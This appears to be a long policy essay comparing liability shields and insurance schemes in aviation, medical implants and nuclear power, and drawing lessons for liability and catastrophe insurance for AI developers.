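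The economists linked the federal aircraft register to accident records from 1982 to 2003. In one comparison, they measured how the gap in accidents between planes over and under 18 years old changed after 1994, when manufacturers' liability ended for most of the fleet at once. In the other, they used only the years after 1994 and followed planes as they passed that age. Both comparisons adjusted for a plane's age, model and year of manufacture. The working version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), found that accidents fell by 11.2% in the first comparison and 11.6% in the second. The final estimate was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). As a check, the economists pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, and the effect disappeared.

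Pilots and owners changed their habits. In the 2008 version, the share of flying done at night, about 13% on average, fell by roughly two thirds, though the survey covered only two years after the Act. Owners also retired old planes sooner. Precautions were harder to measure, because the records list them only for planes that had accidents, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. The economists therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots at about the same rate. Among those accidents, the share of precautions taken, such as wearing seat belts, filing flight plans and getting yearly inspections, rose by about a tenth.

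The direction of the result is believable, but part of the gain comes from less flying. The economists measured the chance that a plane has an accident in a given year, so a plane that stays in its hangar counts as safer. The number of lives saved is also uncertain. The 2008 version estimated 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. The estimate for deaths assumes that they fell in proportion to accidents, but the paper's own breakdown found a fall only in minor accidents. Tabarrok's summary of the final paper also reports a fall in major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. Minor accidents plausibly fell most, because a pilot already has a strong reason to avoid a fatal crash, whatever his family could win in court.

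The study can't show how the Act affected the design of new aircraft, because its method requires holding the design fixed. Makers can still be held liable for accidents in a new plane's first 18 years, so the Act removed only their later liability. At the 8% interest rate used earlier, $100 million due 18 years after a sale is equivalent to a cost of about $25 million on the day of the sale. The safety incentive has probably weakened most for faults that develop slowly, such as metal fatigue.

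Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. They blame it for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, which left people flying older ones, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. If this is right, a liability shield could improve safety by getting people into newer planes, even if makers took slightly less care over each one. But the estimate depends on blaming liability for nearly all of the fall in sales, and high interest rates and fuel prices also discouraged buyers in those years.

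### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report 651 such suits. DuPont won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while the material had brought in only a few thousand dollars. In the formula, q was close to zero, but the defence bills alone were enough to make DuPont stop selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, and about 60% of suppliers in an industry survey said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

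Galasso and Luo used this retreat as a natural experiment. They sorted medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow classes and compared the classes made up mostly of implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves might have scared inventors off. Patenting in the two groups had moved together before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell 36% below the level implied by the trend in other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. FDA applications for implants in the riskiest device class fell by about half relative to other devices in that class. The chemical companies went on patenting new polymers as before, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

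The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which Congress passed in August 1998, lets companies that supply raw materials or parts for medical implants get a suit dismissed early if they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and their material was not defective. A court can bring a supplier back into the case after a verdict, but only over the supplier's own negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it five times and won each time.

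Implant patents caught up with those for other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on the decline. Implant makers had meanwhile found substitute materials and offered suppliers insurance, which could also explain the recovery. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the years before and after the Act about 9% of the time.

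Patent counts don't measure injuries. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and companies at least $4.1 billion a year, but this doesn't fully allow for the harm that some of those devices would have done. Surgeons across the country, for example, had liked Vitek's implant until it failed. But the number of patents fell among the most cited as well as the least cited, so the lawsuits did not just weed out bad ideas.

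The economists say the same thing could happen in AI, since large companies may supply a common input to many small ones that a serious accident would bankrupt. The comparison fits a chip maker or a cloud company better than a model developer. Vitek had to shape DuPont's plastic into an implant, whereas a language model produces most of the output of an app built on it. A developer whose model produced the harmful answer would struggle to show that the model was not defective, even under a law worded like the 1998 Act.

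### Whether liability deters

Polinsky and Shavell published their sceptical article two years before the final aircraft paper, but the aircraft result fits their argument. They reviewed studies of aircraft, the DTP vaccine and cars. While aircraft makers' liability costs grew about ninefold, the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for decades, fell more slowly. The DTP vaccine did not change during the flood of lawsuits in the 1980s. For cars, the risk analyst John Graham found no statistical link between liability and road deaths from 1950 to 1988. Polinsky and Shavell take these results as support for their doubts about product liability, which they would hold even if juries made no mistakes.

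Goldberg and Zipursky draw nearly the opposite lesson from Graham's research. He had also examined five hazards, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that liability was never necessary, because other pressures would eventually have produced a fix, but that it contributed in most cases and sometimes brought the fix sooner. An earlier fix can save many lives. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before their recall.

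Goldberg and Zipursky mainly object to where Polinsky and Shavell place the burden of proof. The studies are few and rely on rough data, and two earlier reviews of the same research had reached no conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell treat this lack of proof as a reason to drop liability, yet they accept that reputation motivates firms to make safe products based on a few episodes such as Tylenol. Goldberg and Zipursky add that aircraft are an odd product to generalise from. The technology that keeps a plane safe is largely the technology that keeps it in the air, so its maker would work on it even without lawsuits. They also argue that if liability and regulation do the same job, this is no more a reason to abolish liability than to abolish regulation.

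The complaint about proof seems right, because an effect too small to detect in noisy accident statistics could still prevent many injuries. The point about duplication is less convincing. Polinsky and Shavell can answer that liability costs more than regulation, though they would have to add up the cost of regulation to show this, and they don't. Goldberg and Zipursky also make an argument that accident figures can't settle. They think that if a toaster catches fire because its maker carelessly ignored the risk, the person it burns should be able to hold the maker to account.

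Some evidence does point to deterrence. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large companies. Eads and Reuter found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what courts wanted from them.

The best recent evidence comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched large federal lawsuits against 45 leading companies with those companies' FDA applications from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced suits over a type of device, for about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for a new device of that type. It did not cut back on other types, and its applications recovered after the suits ended. Companies probably delay partly because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign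 as evidence that the old design was defective.

Devices that companies introduced during the suits had fewer reports of injury and death, and those reports made up a smaller share of all reports about the devices. The improvement was even larger for devices introduced after the suits. The companies also filed more safety-related patents. Nobody knows how many patients received each device, so the drop in reports may partly reflect fewer patients, but that would not as easily explain the smaller share or the additional patents.

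Dangerous devices lead to more lawsuits, so Galasso and Luo needed to separate the effect of a suit from the effect of the danger. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report problems in bulk, and it kept 5.8 million of these reports out of its public database. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely, so a company's q depended on what lawyers could look up as well as on how dangerous its device was. After the *Riegel* decision in 2008, suits over devices with premarket approval fell compared with suits over other high-risk devices. That confirms that preemption lowered q, but it doesn't show whether the protected devices became less safe.

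Liability does not always discourage invention. In the 1980s, large American companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. Medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to demand safer equipment. Finkelstein's vaccine study suggests that liability can discourage invention, though it could not isolate the effect of the liability shield. The implant case seems unusual because plaintiffs sued a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product and could easily leave the market.

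### Where the aircraft result should carry over

Helland and Tabarrok doubt that their finding applies widely, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots can learn a lot about their planes. Accidents fell because the people who lost the right to sue could prevent accidents more easily than a company that had sold the plane decades earlier. People on the ground could not do this, and Congress let them keep their right to sue. Polinsky and Shavell likewise think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers.

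| Person harmed | Could that person have reduced the risk? | Can the maker still change the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of a 20-year-old plane | Yes, by flying less at night or getting more inspections | Hardly |
| Lawyer who files a brief with invented cases from an AI tool | Yes, by checking the citations | Yes |
| Patient whose doctor relied on an AI tool | Very little, though the doctor could | Yes |
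| Teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot | Very little | Yes |
| Bystander shot by someone a chatbot helped | No | Yes |

Lawyers are the closest match to pilots. They are trained, can check a citation in minutes and face penalties if they don't, so shielding the developer from liability might well make them more careful. This is the theory behind the RISE Act. It is harder to apply to doctors. A doctor who orders a scan can compare the AI tool's reading with her own, but if she uses the tool because it finds tumours she would miss, she has no easy way to catch its mistakes. The theory therefore gets weaker as the tools get better than the professionals who use them.

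AI also differs from old aircraft in the table's last column. Cessna could do almost nothing about a plane it had sold in 1976, so ending its liability for that plane removed little incentive for safety. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a shield would remove an incentive that could still make the model safer. Models that anyone can download are closer to the old Cessna, because the developer can't recall the copies. But when a criminal uses such a model to commit fraud, the victim is usually a bystander, and the 1994 Act left bystanders free to sue.

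## Nuclear power

In 1957, Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which capped what a reactor owner could owe the public after an accident and in exchange required owners to carry insurance. The 1994 aircraft law, by contrast, ended some lawsuits without replacing them with anything. Several writers now propose a bargain similar to Price–Anderson for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

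Utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. A bad accident could cost more than a utility owned, and insurers had no accident history they could use to set a price.

### Who pays after an accident

The current sums come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
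| Private insurance for the site | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Payments collected after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $15.8 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set sum |

The first two layers total about $16.3 billion, which caps the industry's liability. In 1957 the federal government promised to pay the second layer. In 1975 Congress began replacing that promise with payments from reactor owners, who pay into this layer only after an accident uses up the first. Each owner then owes up to $165.9 million per reactor, even if the accident happened at another owner's plant. Owners need to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait nearly seven years for the full amount. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress must consider further help, but the Act doesn't specify a source for the money.

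Congress last renewed the Act in 2024, for reactors licensed up to the end of 2065. Reactors under 100 megawatts are exempt from the second layer. They need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government pays further damages up to a total of $560 million.

The Act also makes the reactor's owner assume all liability to the public for nuclear damage, so a company that sold the plant a faulty valve does not pay the victims. DuPont's experience with jaw implants shows why suppliers wanted this. But the valve maker loses its own reason to be careful, except where the owner checks its work or drops it as a supplier. After a severe release, owners also waive most of their legal defences, and victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that the radiation made them ill.

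The largest test was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed about 2,000 residents' health claims for lack of evidence. The accident cost the scheme about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, and no American accident has reached the second layer.

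### When the harm is larger than the company

The cap looks less generous given that a company without one could pay no more than its assets plus its insurance, however large the harm. That total is the most D can be in the earlier formula. Economists call a company that owes more than it can pay "judgment-proof".

Suppose an AI system could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe and its developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. A safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points.

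- Society gains 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $500 million a year.
- The company saves 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year.

If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, the company would not buy it, even though society would want it to and the victims are certain to sue and win. Raising damages, Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability, would not help because the company is already paying everything it has. The nonprofits suing to freeze new models in California want a court order for much the same reason.

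Insurance closes only part of this gap. Cristian Trout estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. If the developer in the example bought that much, and its premium fell in proportion to the risk, the safeguard would save it another $10 million a year. Insurance would have to work mainly through something other than price, such as inspections.

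### Safety under the cap

Opponents of the Price–Anderson cap call it a subsidy, because owners would pay more for insurance without it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. All three estimates depend on how often the worst accidents happen and how much they cost, which nobody knows well. The damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

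The Supreme Court considered whether the liability cap makes owners careless in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A trial judge had struck the cap down, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsibility. The government defended the Price-Anderson Act, and the Court upheld it, reasoning that regulators still had to license every plant and that a bad accident could bankrupt the utility anyway. The Three Mile Island accident supported the second point a year later, when the cleanup cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. Federal rules now require owners to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites.

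The government was less successful in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had been contaminated at home, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The Justice Department argued in an amicus brief that federal law preempted the award. Five justices disagreed, partly because Congress had assumed, when it passed the Price–Anderson Act, that state injury law would still apply.

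Insurers' inspections seem to provide useful information about risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of coverage, inspects each site and adds a surcharge for plants it considers riskier. These surcharges tend to match the findings of government inspectors, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout also cites a 1981 study that found premiums implied damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

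The surcharges are probably too small to change owners' behavior much. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for its first layer, while a single reactor can earn hundreds of millions. The second layer gives owners a stronger incentive, since an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could cost a company with ten reactors more than $1.6 billion. That charge doesn't depend on how safe a company's own reactors are, just as the vaccine tax on a dose doesn't depend on the vaccine's safety, but it gives every owner a reason to monitor safety at other plants.

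After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they send teams of experienced staff to review one another's plants. Owners must join the institute to get cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a customer-owned mutual that insures the plants themselves. The institute normally keeps its findings private, but it made an exception for Philadelphia Electric. Regulators had shut the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute sent the company's board and the regulator the warnings that the company had not heeded, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

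No American power reactor has suffered core damage since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after the accident, so it isn't possible to say how much of this record is due to insurers and peer reviews. The liability cap doesn't explain the improvement either, because it had been in place for 22 years before the accident.

### Trout's proposal for AI

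*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues for copying most of the nuclear scheme. The developer of an advanced model would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap liability well above what the company could pay alone, so that the cap would not reduce what victims could collect. He thinks a limit far beyond $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

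His second reason for compulsory insurance is that the companies that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a remote and disputed cost into a yearly expense, even for a company whose chief executive thinks the risk is imaginary.

By 2025 Trout had changed his mind about which problem matters most. He used leading developers' finances in mid-2025 to assess whether they could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on whether their investors kept backing them. But he doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to set aside $20 billion in cash for accidents. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, which leaves little money for research into rare disasters,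 and on founders' overconfidence.

His later proposal is therefore narrower. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, and only against named catastrophes. Policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has no reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool if they refused. With one insurer for everybody, no competitor could undercut it by asking fewer questions. (Trout now works for a company that insures AI systems, though it did not fund this research.)

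The nuclear industry had two advantages over AI here. First, every reactor needs a federal licence, so the government can make insurance a condition of operating. AI developers need no licence, though one bill now in Congress would require approval before release. Second, utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes with each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

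Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal closer to the second nuclear layer, in which AI companies would jointly pay any damages that one of them could not pay. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had four rivals that could also pay $100 billion each. The safeguard would still save the developer only $50 million a year, but it would save the rivals a combined $200 million a year, so they would have good reason to press for it. But they would need permission to inspect a competitor, and the administration has already refused AI companies an exemption from antitrust law.

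### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to have a larger role in governing AI. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had described tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), Weil replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

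Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages to smaller accidents that came close to a catastrophe. Suppose the dangerous system is twenty times as likely to cause a modest accident as a catastrophe, and the same safeguard prevents both. The safeguard then cuts the yearly chance of the modest accident by one percentage point. If a court added $45 billion in punitive damages to the modest accident, an amount the company could pay, the safeguard would save the company another $450 million a year. Together with the original $50 million, the company's savings would equal society's gain.

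The arithmetic depends on the two accidents having the same cause. Weil worries that developers would eliminate the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the large risk. To decide that, courts would need expert evidence about systems that experts don't fully understand.

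American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 it held that juries may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. If the modest accident did $50 million of harm, Weil's award would be 900 times as large. A statute setting out the formula might be more likely than a jury's decision to survive a constitutional challenge, but that is a guess.

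Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, even without a catastrophe, if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are the main sceptics. They point to insurance against hacking, where insurers have had trouble judging how well individual companies protect themselves. If AI insurers have the same trouble, their premiums won't reward careful developers.

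Trout largely concedes this but says insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as many cyber insurers do with customers that don't require a second login step. Even a premium based only on a company's size and line of business would discourage it from deploying its models too widely. He notes that insurers have coped fairly well with rare disasters they had considered, such as reactor accidents, and badly with those they had not, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. People have thought a great deal about AI catastrophes, but an actual one might be of a kind they did not consider.

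The prices insurers quote suggest that they are unsure about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the insured sum each year, compared with about 0.3% for nuclear sites. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose getting cover from investors instead. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, which pays investors high interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make the bonds compulsory, and an independent safety index would set each developer's interest rate. They estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. That is at most 0.05% of the $1 trillion in the example, so most of the value would come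 from the audits behind the index. The disaster is also difficult to define, a problem that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises for AI insurance modelled on the international nuclear agreements. A radiation leak is easy to recognise, but people could argue for years over whether a blackout was an "AI incident".

Ordinary insurers are meanwhile becoming less willing to cover AI harms. Most business policies once covered these harms because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American liability insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the insurers' concern with a faulty inspection system that could pass thousands of bad products before anyone noticed, producing thousands of identical claims.

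It is unclear how many insurers use the clauses. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cited a lawyer who said in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. In September most policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), but by November *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

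American insurers also exclude nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, but they do so because the Price–Anderson Act covers those accidents. No comparable scheme covers the AI losses that insurers exclude. The company that used or built the system bears those losses, and victims bear whatever the company cannot pay.
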